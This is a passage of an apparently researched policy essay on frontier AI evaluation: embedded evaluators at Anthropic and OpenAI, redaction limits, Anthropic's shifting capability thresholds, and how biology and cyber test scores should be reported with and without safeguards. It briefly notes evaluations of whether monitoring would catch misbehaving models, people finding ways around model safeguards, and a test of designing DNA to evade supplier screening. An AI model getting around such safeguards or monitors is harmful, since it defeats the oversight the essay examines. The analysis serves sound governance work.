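The first results came out three weeks after the announcement, and they clearly depended on access that testing through an API would not have given. Anthropic had stated in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

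Readers outside Anthropic saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

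Anthropic's executives can weigh METR's reasoning, but because of the redactions a regulator has to take most of it on trust, even though METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can reach their own view.

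The assessment raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In Weiss's terms, this is conceptual use. There is no public sign so far that the assessment changed a particular decision at Anthropic.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of this work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not, so little of it is dangerous capability evaluation in the strict sense. But the terms of the agreements could apply just as well to a test for biological or cyber risk.

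Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use. It can read the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal evaluations and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

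Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious for early warning, because the release of those models is still undecided, and outsiders will be able to read only about models that customers already have. But Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that committee is willing to act, an unpublished report could matter more than a published one.

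Apollo Research works under different limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Under its terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

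Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to use this channel. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

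| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | What it can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The model through an API, plus a little extra information | A summary of its tests and judgment | The launch, but only with a preliminary result |
| METR's review of the February 2026 report | The report and some private material | Its criticism of the evidence and its own conclusion | The report's text and later surveys |
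| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and a private risk report | Its conclusions, but not most of the best evidence | Later risk reports and outside opinion |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction | Training and monitoring of later models |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Results on released models only | The board's safety committee |

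None of these arrangements lets the evaluator stop a release, and working inside a company doesn't make an evaluation co-designed. An embedded team can spend months reading internal files and still write a report without addressing any question that decision-makers have. OpenAI and METR, for example, agree on which training run to examine, but METR then sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. This arrangement resembles the Pacific center's work for water managers, and its results are probably the most likely of the four to be used. It is also the least like an independent check, and Mowshowitz compared it to contract work.

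### Which choices to share

Usefulness and independence conflict much more for some choices than for others, though people often discuss them as a single trade-off across the whole project. A company that tells evaluators when it will decide whether to launch makes the evaluation more useful and gains almost no power over the result, but it could gain a great deal of power by picking the test questions.

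| Choice | What decision-makers should do | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, options and date | Name them | Judge whether a test could inform the decision in time |
| Risk that would change the decision | State it before the test | Work out which results would indicate that much risk |
| Tasks, elicitation and scoring | Point out safety hazards and factual errors | Choose them |
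| Access | Set security rules and explain refusals | Ask for what they need and publish what they did not get |
| Form of report | Comment on a blank mock-up | Write the report |
| Interpretation | Publish a separate reply if they disagree | Decide what the results mean |
| Redactions | Request them for reasons agreed in advance | State how they affect the conclusions |

Scope is the hardest of these choices to divide between the company and the evaluators. A company can legitimately limit an evaluation to one model or training run, because every extra system takes staff time and creates another way for secrets to leak. But it could also choose the run in which it expects the fewest problems. Evaluators can guard against this by asking for a list of available models and runs, choosing from it themselves, and reporting anything the company rules out.

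Redactions are difficult for a similar reason. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a company regards as most valuable can overlap with the evidence an evaluator needs to show that a model is dangerous. For example, if a new training method made a model much better at research, details of the method would be commercially valuable and also the best evidence that the next model will be more dangerous. Evaluators could still publish the size of the effect without the method, or show the evidence to someone obliged to keep it confidential, as Transluce will do with the board's committee.

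Evaluators can also safely give some decision-makers more influence than others. A regulator has no model to sell, so letting it help choose the question is less risky. Evaluators could agree on the question and the date with the regulator, and ask the company only for access and factual corrections. But the regulator may have political reasons to prefer a particular answer, so here too the evaluators should choose the tasks and interpret the results themselves.

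### Keeping a record of who chose what

A dated log would make these divisions visible. In a hypothetical entry, a company asks on April 3 to drop a test of whether its model can plan an attack over several days, because the test would take too long. The evaluators offer a shorter version, and the company accepts it on April 5. The final report notes that the evaluation might have missed abilities that appear only in longer tasks.

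The log entry helps the evaluators if someone later accuses them of making the test easy, since readers can see who asked for the change and what was given up for it. It also helps the company show that it did not choose the tasks or the pass mark, if the model passes and critics suspect the test was rigged. If the model fails, the log shows that the evaluators did not move the pass mark after seeing the score.

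Parts of such a record already exist. METR discloses whether redactions affected its findings. Transluce plans to report each request for access, OpenAI's answer and the effect on Transluce's conclusions, and to document its working conditions under a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could request redactions or withdraw, and saw the draft, but their approval was not required. These records mostly cover access and publication, and would be more useful if they also included who proposed each question and threshold.

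Even a complete log would not show the questions that an evaluator never asked for fear of losing access. The contract would reduce that fear if it set a fixed term that the company could not cut short because of an unwelcome finding, and if it let the evaluator announce publicly that the company had declined to renew. Companies would probably resist the fixed term more than the right to announce, since they have to be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets. They could keep that power by listing the grounds for removal in advance and letting someone outside the company judge whether those grounds apply.

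## Setting thresholds that still hold when a model reaches them

If evaluators and decision-makers decide in advance which results call for which action, they need a threshold they can still apply months later, when a model gets close to it. This has proved hard. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and had reworded it four times by July 2026.

### One risk, three kinds of threshold

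A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely or how severe the harm may be. A test-score cut-off is a specific result on a particular test. The table shows one biological risk in each form. The first version is close to Anthropic's wording for known weapons, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Kind | The risk written that way | What someone must know to apply it |
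|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree produce and release a known pathogen. | What counts as significant help, and whether the model gives it |
| Risk threshold | Releasing the model would add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. | How many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how many the safeguards would stop |
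| Test-score cut-off | Science graduates with the model have at least three times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. | The score |

The cut-off is the easiest to apply, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test. The protocol study that CSIS described would put a model well over this cut-off. A company that had picked the laboratory trial, where models made no significant difference, would probably have concluded that its model was safely below it.

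A risk threshold comes closest to what people care about, and it accounts for safeguards. If filters stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse, the risk falls even though the model is just as capable. But nobody can check a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 against experience.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* explains why most companies have settled on capability thresholds for biology. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and capability thresholds track risk better than compute thresholds, which limit the computing power used to train a model. But this compromise leaves every company's threshold dependent on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and no two companies have agreed on what that word means.

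Companies also use different baselines for comparison. In May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI used the tools of 2021. Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. A moving baseline can hide a large change. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points over the last one, no single comparison looks alarming, but after six models the chance has risen by thirty points. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but over time it becomes less informative about how much difference one more model would make.

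### "If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place"

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability. It described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This design is attractive because a company chooses the safeguards before it knows which model will need them, when no launch date depends on the choice.

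*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) recounts the history of the idea, which Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop in 2023 before leading Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. One aim was to make a company work harder on safeguards, since missing its own published standard would be embarrassing. Karnofsky thinks this worked for the filters against biological misuse. Making them hard to get around required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made that help easier to get.

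The first version also named the tests in advance and called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", to give warning while models were still well short of the threshold. But evaluators could not work out how big the buffer was. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer's size, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

Version 2.0 dropped both the named tests and the fixed buffer. Anthropic instead had to make the case that each model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Although the threshold was now vaguer, the rule was stricter because Anthropic had to add safeguards when it was in doubt. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 followed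 from that rule.

Later versions kept changing the thresholds and what followed from them:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Linked capability levels to required safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced named tests with a case for each model; added an AI research threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for help to state weapons programs |
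| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Kept only the higher AI research threshold; separated company plans from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified what doubling the pace of AI progress means |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold again |

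Version 2.1 also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. An executive can therefore know the threshold in advance but not what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

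### The grey zone

Karnofsky attributes this to a "grey zone" in which the evidence shows neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

Anthropic called its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Quick tests cannot settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because Anthropic's models now pass most of them, and passing shows only that the company can't rule the danger out. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

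Karnofsky once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious danger, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. There now seem to be two separate points, possibly years apart. A company reaches the first when it can no longer show that a model is safe, and the second when it can convince outsiders that the model is dangerous. A threshold meant to mark both will come too late for companies to avoid the danger or too early to persuade governments.

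The grey zone can be much shorter in cybersecurity. OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level to concluding that it had. It could move this quickly because evaluators could give Astra real software and watch it break in, whereas in biology they cannot test the harmful act itself. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that the relevant threshold was also better defined in cybersecurity than in biology, and that experts had warned for years as models passed milestones on the way to it.

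Because of this limit, evaluators acting in good faith will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed a weapons threshold, and will go on doing so until quite late. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that showing a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about nearly the whole route to a weapon, while a single missing or uncertain step is enough to show that it has not.

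### The price of declaring a crossing

People at Anthropic generally understood the next thresholds in the company's old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

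Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky expected it to do the public little good. He wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. This is one person's account, and he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults because he was arguing for the new one. But it is an uncomfortable account for an employee to publish, and the rule could be expected to create such pressure.

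An if-then rule uses one word, "crossed", for both a finding about what the model can do and a decision about how to respond. According to the cost-loss rule, a more expensive safeguard should require a higher probability of harm, so cost should affect the decision, though it should not affect the estimate of what the model can do. If a finding automatically commits the company to something ruinous, people who object to that consequence have a strong reason to dispute the finding instead.

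Version 3.0 loosened the connection between findings and required actions, in part by ending the company's implied promise to pause. Karnofsky expects honest risk reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion has less extreme consequences. That seems right, but executives can also ignore a finding more easily when it doesn't require them to act.

### What the new wording changed

The two thresholds Anthropic reworded in 2026 show how much can depend on a phrase. The February column comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

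| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: the model's role | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Novel weapons: possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration |

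Suppose a team that already employs a leading virologist finishes its work in half the time because of a model. The model might cross the February threshold because it has significantly helped the team, but it would not cross the July one because it has not replaced the virologist. Anthropic also defined some of its terms more precisely. The scarce experts number perhaps a few hundred people, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

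The new wording is broader in one respect, since it covers less destructive weapons than the old one. But its description of the model's role made the threshold harder to meet. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the February wording.

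The AI research threshold has moved further. Until February 2026, the lower of Anthropic's two levels was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this level two weeks after Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached it. GovAI explains that the one remaining threshold was the old policy's working definition of the higher level. The old policy also committed Anthropic to writing a case, once a model reached the lower level, showing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that commitment too.

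Even the higher threshold was hard to interpret, because readers could not tell whether fitting two years of progress into one meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies the pace of progress, a much more demanding standard because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for 9-fold progress overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold progress (9 × 9).

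Suppose AI progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5 without help from AI, and AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but this doesn't meet the threshold in version 3.4, which also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. The definition is coherent, but it means that a model could account for half of AI progress, in this sense, without meeting the threshold.

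### Correcting a bad line, or moving an expensive one

There is a good case that these revisions corrected badly drawn thresholds. Anthropic wrote the first ones when language models were essentially chat programs, and some turned out to be set at the wrong level. For example, the company decided that the level of autonomous ability it had originally worried about did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The phrase "significantly help" was also vague enough to cover almost any useful model. Escaping expensive obligations would have been an odd reason to change the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, because Version 3.0 had already reduced the company's own plan at that level to some policy work and extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

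The argument that Anthropic weakened its commitments as they became burdensome depends mostly on timing. The company removed the lower AI research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had reached it, and it reworded the novel-weapons threshold the month before METR tested Claude Mythos 5. In May 2025, it had narrowed its security standard just before applying it for the first time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those the company abandoned.

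Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change or get around its threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good. Mowshowitz objects, however, that a commitment is only worth having if a company sometimes keeps it when it would rather not. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants much stronger justification for changes made in response to a model that is about to arrive.

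Timing alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. People usually discover that a threshold is badly worded when they first try to apply it, which is also when it first threatens to constrain them. The removal of the lower AI research threshold looks worst, because Anthropic removed a line that its models were close to and kept one that was further away. But the company had already promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, so it kept some of the scrutiny that the old threshold would have required.

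### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with doubt

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define capability levels with vague adjectives. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum compared in May 2025, OpenAI's High level in biology required "meaningful" help to novices, and Google DeepMind's threshold required "significant" help to people with few resources. *AI and Biological Risk* treats OpenAI's High and Critical levels as roughly equivalent to Anthropic's old thresholds for known and novel weapons, although their baselines differ.

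OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ more in what they do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has repeatedly treated models as if they had reached its High capability threshold, including ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra. This worked well partly because the safeguards for that level were largely ready. Google DeepMind instead relies on its alert threshold, which let it respond to Gemini 2.5 Pro's cybersecurity results without claiming that the model was already dangerous.

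### Agreeing on the money before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have faced a similar problem with disasters. A forecast often gave them several days' warning of a flood, but donors tended to pay only after seeing the damage. Since the 2010s, the Red Cross, the World Food Programme and others have used forecast-based financing to fund action before a disaster hits. Before the season starts, agencies, governments and donors agree on which forecast will trigger action, what each agency will do, and where the money will come from.

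To set the trigger, the agencies look at past disasters to find out how high a river has to rise before it seriously harms people. They then check how reliably forecasters can predict that level, and choose actions that staff can finish in the time available. Once a forecast reaches the trigger, the money goes out without further debate. Everyone accepts that the agencies will occasionally spend money preparing for a flood that doesn't arrive.

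Bangladesh used such a plan for floods on the Jamuna River in 2020, with two triggers and money from the United Nations' emergency fund. On July 4 a forecast about ten days ahead met the first trigger, and agencies began to prepare. On July 11 a forecast about five days ahead met the second, which released the aid. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to each of more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked.

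Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared households that got the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed on less costly terms. This was not a randomized trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It also compared early money with no money, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from acting before the flood.

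AI companies cannot copy the plan directly. Flood forecasters can use decades of river levels to set a trigger, and a gauge to check whether they were right. The agencies also have little reason to deny that a forecast has reached the trigger, because they then receive money for work they want to do. An AI company has to pay when its model crosses a threshold, which gives it a reason to deny the crossing, so an AI trigger needs more protection from the people who apply it.

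### What a better threshold would include

The two triggers in Bangladesh are a useful example for early warning levels. The agencies began cheap preparations on an uncertain forecast and waited for a better one before spending most of the money. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes something similar for AI. Companies would keep their existing thresholds as red lines and add lower levels based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it.

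Each level could cover one obstacle on the way to an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three abilities that would remove such obstacles: finding viruses that could cause epidemics, coaching someone through laboratory work, and planning an attack without being caught. A company might decide that its engineers will start building stronger filters within two weeks if novices with a model complete a harmless laboratory task twice as fast as novices without it. The company could act on that result even though it would not prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for AI research.

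More levels would give companies more to argue about, and a badly chosen task could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Still, a false alarm that requires a few weeks of engineering is much easier to accept than one that stops a launch. The proposal leaves the choice of levels to people with more expertise.

A threshold also needs a default action for when the evidence is ambiguous, as it probably will be. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model as having reached the threshold when there was doubt. By contrast, Anthropic will treat the current AI research threshold as met if it determines that the conditions hold, so a model stays below the threshold while doubt remains. This may be the most important change in the wording, although it has attracted less attention than the thresholds themselves.

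When evaluators cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the best default depends on how burdensome the response is. Filters and access limits are fairly easy to bear and a company can remove them later, so it makes sense to apply them in every such case. Few companies would accept the same default for withholding a model, and a rule they are certain to abandon would not protect anyone. For a more burdensome action, the default could be a short delay for more tests, with a deadline for a decision.

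The policy should name who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and they can also propose changes to the policy, including moving the threshold. The board has to approve any change, which is a real check, but it depends heavily on what those two tell it. In Bangladesh, the forecasts came from flood forecasters, and the agencies that received the money could not alter them. An AI company could similarly let an outside evaluator or a board committee judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, and leave the response to the executives.

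Finally, a company needs a rule for changing its thresholds. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect and records the differences, so outsiders can trace almost every change described here. However, nothing in that rule prevents the company from loosening a threshold while it is testing a model that might cross it. Humanitarian agencies can revise their triggers between flood seasons, but AI companies release models too often to have a similar gap. They could get much the same protection by applying a looser threshold only to models that start testing at least 60 days after the change, while stricter thresholds could take effect immediately.

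During those 60 days, the company would judge each new model under both wordings and publish both answers. If Anthropic had done this in May 2026, it would have had to state whether Mythos 5 could "significantly help" a team build a novel weapon, as well as whether it could replace the team's experts. Readers could then have seen whether the new wording changed the conclusion.

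## Turning test scores into statements about consequences

Even a well-drawn threshold is little use to executives who can't tell what a test score means. In spring 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The earlier model o1 had scored the same, but OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and the equal scores hid a difference between the models. When SecureBio, one of the test's creators, made both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

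*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and that o3 outperformed 94% of them in direct comparisons. Without those comparisons, even 44% sounds like a failed exam. An executive who saw only the 59% would have missed both the improvement over o1 and the lead over the experts.

### What an executive needs to know

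*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI products in general. If a report gives a chatbot's error rate as 11%, a manager still has to ask 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

An evaluation report on a dangerous capability should state who could now do something they could not do before, and what that is. It should also state which tools this is compared with, whether the safeguards were on or off during the test, and what result would have led the evaluators to a different conclusion.

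Evaluators need to state a specific consequence, such as "a science graduate could grow a known virus," rather than report that "the model has advanced biology knowledge." CSIS adds that they should name the obstacle the model removes, the physical and human obstacles that remain, and any way the same skill helps defenders.

A comparison with experts is useful only if the report describes the experts. *Position*, a paper that reviewed 115 human baselines, argues that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. A model that outperforms five graduate students who had an hour might not outperform a specialist who had a week. The report also has to specify which safeguards were active, because a low score might only mean that the model refused to answer.

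### What company reports left out

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies published strong scores and concluded that their models were safe enough, but mostly did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's report on o3 contained four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. It did not say what result would have changed this conclusion.

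OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right, since models available that summer made no significant difference in the laboratory trial of 153 novices. But none of the four scores indicated that outcome, and readers could not tell whether OpenAI had good reasons for its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman's other example shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on one test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. For example, if a model completes a task 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in eight tries about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸).

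The score an executive should see depends on who will use the model. A programmer can run eight versions of a piece of code and keep the one that works, so a score that counts a success in any of eight attempts is closer to the model's real usefulness. A novice with eight virus protocols may not be able to tell which is correct, so the single-attempt score may be the better measure for that user.

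Stein-Perlman described the examples of weak elicitation as cherry-picked, since companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Reed and colleagues compared the companies' reports more systematically, using STREAM, a checklist of 28 items that a report on chemical or biological tests should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. All three members of Reed's team had also worked on STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

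The comparison covered the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No company published a sample question or a full account of its elicitation, and none specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

Small omissions could change how a reader interpreted the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which Google had omitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

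### What has improved

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is better on several of these points. It describes the people the model might help and, for each automated test of help with known biological weapons, gives the score above which Anthropic considers a result notable. On the virology test that threshold is the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The card also discloses that Anthropic plans to drop an exercise in which models design DNA to get past DNA suppliers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

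The card includes the scale that experts used to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which Anthropic defines partly as help that "saves expert meaningful time". An executive can understand that definition without knowing virology. Anthropic also reported that its chemists disagreed. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

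No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. Anthropic comes close here to saying what would change its conclusion about novel weapons, but does not explain how many 4s, or from whom, would be enough. MCNAIR agreed with the conclusion but noted that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also criticized Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of the biology and chemistry findings.

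The card is also confusing about safeguards. In the summary of the catastrophic risk findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biology scores came from an earlier version with its safeguards removed, because refusals had lowered the results. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but someone who read only the summary would think every score came from the final model.

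Cybersecurity reports can describe consequences more directly. For example, GPT-6 Astra took over a computer through its browser, and readers don't need a human baseline to understand why that matters.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results for each model both without and with its safeguards. The results without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its filters. The results with safeguards estimate how much the filters and refusals prevent. Executives need both, because the same refusal rate can support different decisions:

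| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | The company can probably sell access or publish the weights. |
| No dangerous ability found | Model often complies | Release is probably safe, but a more capable model will need better safeguards. |
| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Restricted access may be safe if the company protects the weights. Publishing them is not. |
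| Dangerous ability found | Model often complies | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release. |

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found that few companies published results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, even though customers could remove them by retraining the model on their own data. Anthropic reported results for a version that seldom refused, but not for the one it sold. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing detailed comparisons of the model with and without safeguards.

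Test results don't set a firm limit on the danger, whether the model is tested with or without safeguards. People keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a model that refuses every request this month may comply with some of them next month. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused requests. When a model scores higher with safeguards, evaluators should use that score as their estimate of its ability.

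Executives deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra needed to know both what it could do and how often it refused. Its refusal rate on disguised cybersecurity requests mattered because OpenAI had already concluded that the underlying ability was at the company's Critical level. If the model had been harmless, the few requests it did not refuse would hardly have affected the release decision.

### From a score to a probability of harm

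The cost-loss rule needs a probability of harm, which no benchmark provides. Evaluators can ask experts how likely a harm is now, and how likely it would be if a model reached a certain score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that asked experts these questions about pandemics.

The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026. The study covered 13 such assumptions.

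The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% for the year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If these rates held steady, an epidemic would occur on average about once every 330 years at the lower rate and once every 67 years at the higher one. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points also means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

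Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. An executive who relied on the forecasts and waited until 2030 would have been badly unprepared.

Experts can estimate the value of safeguards in the same way. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to trick them and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An AI company can put only the first of these safeguards in place itself, so it should not credit its own filters with the whole reduction.

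### Objections to the estimates

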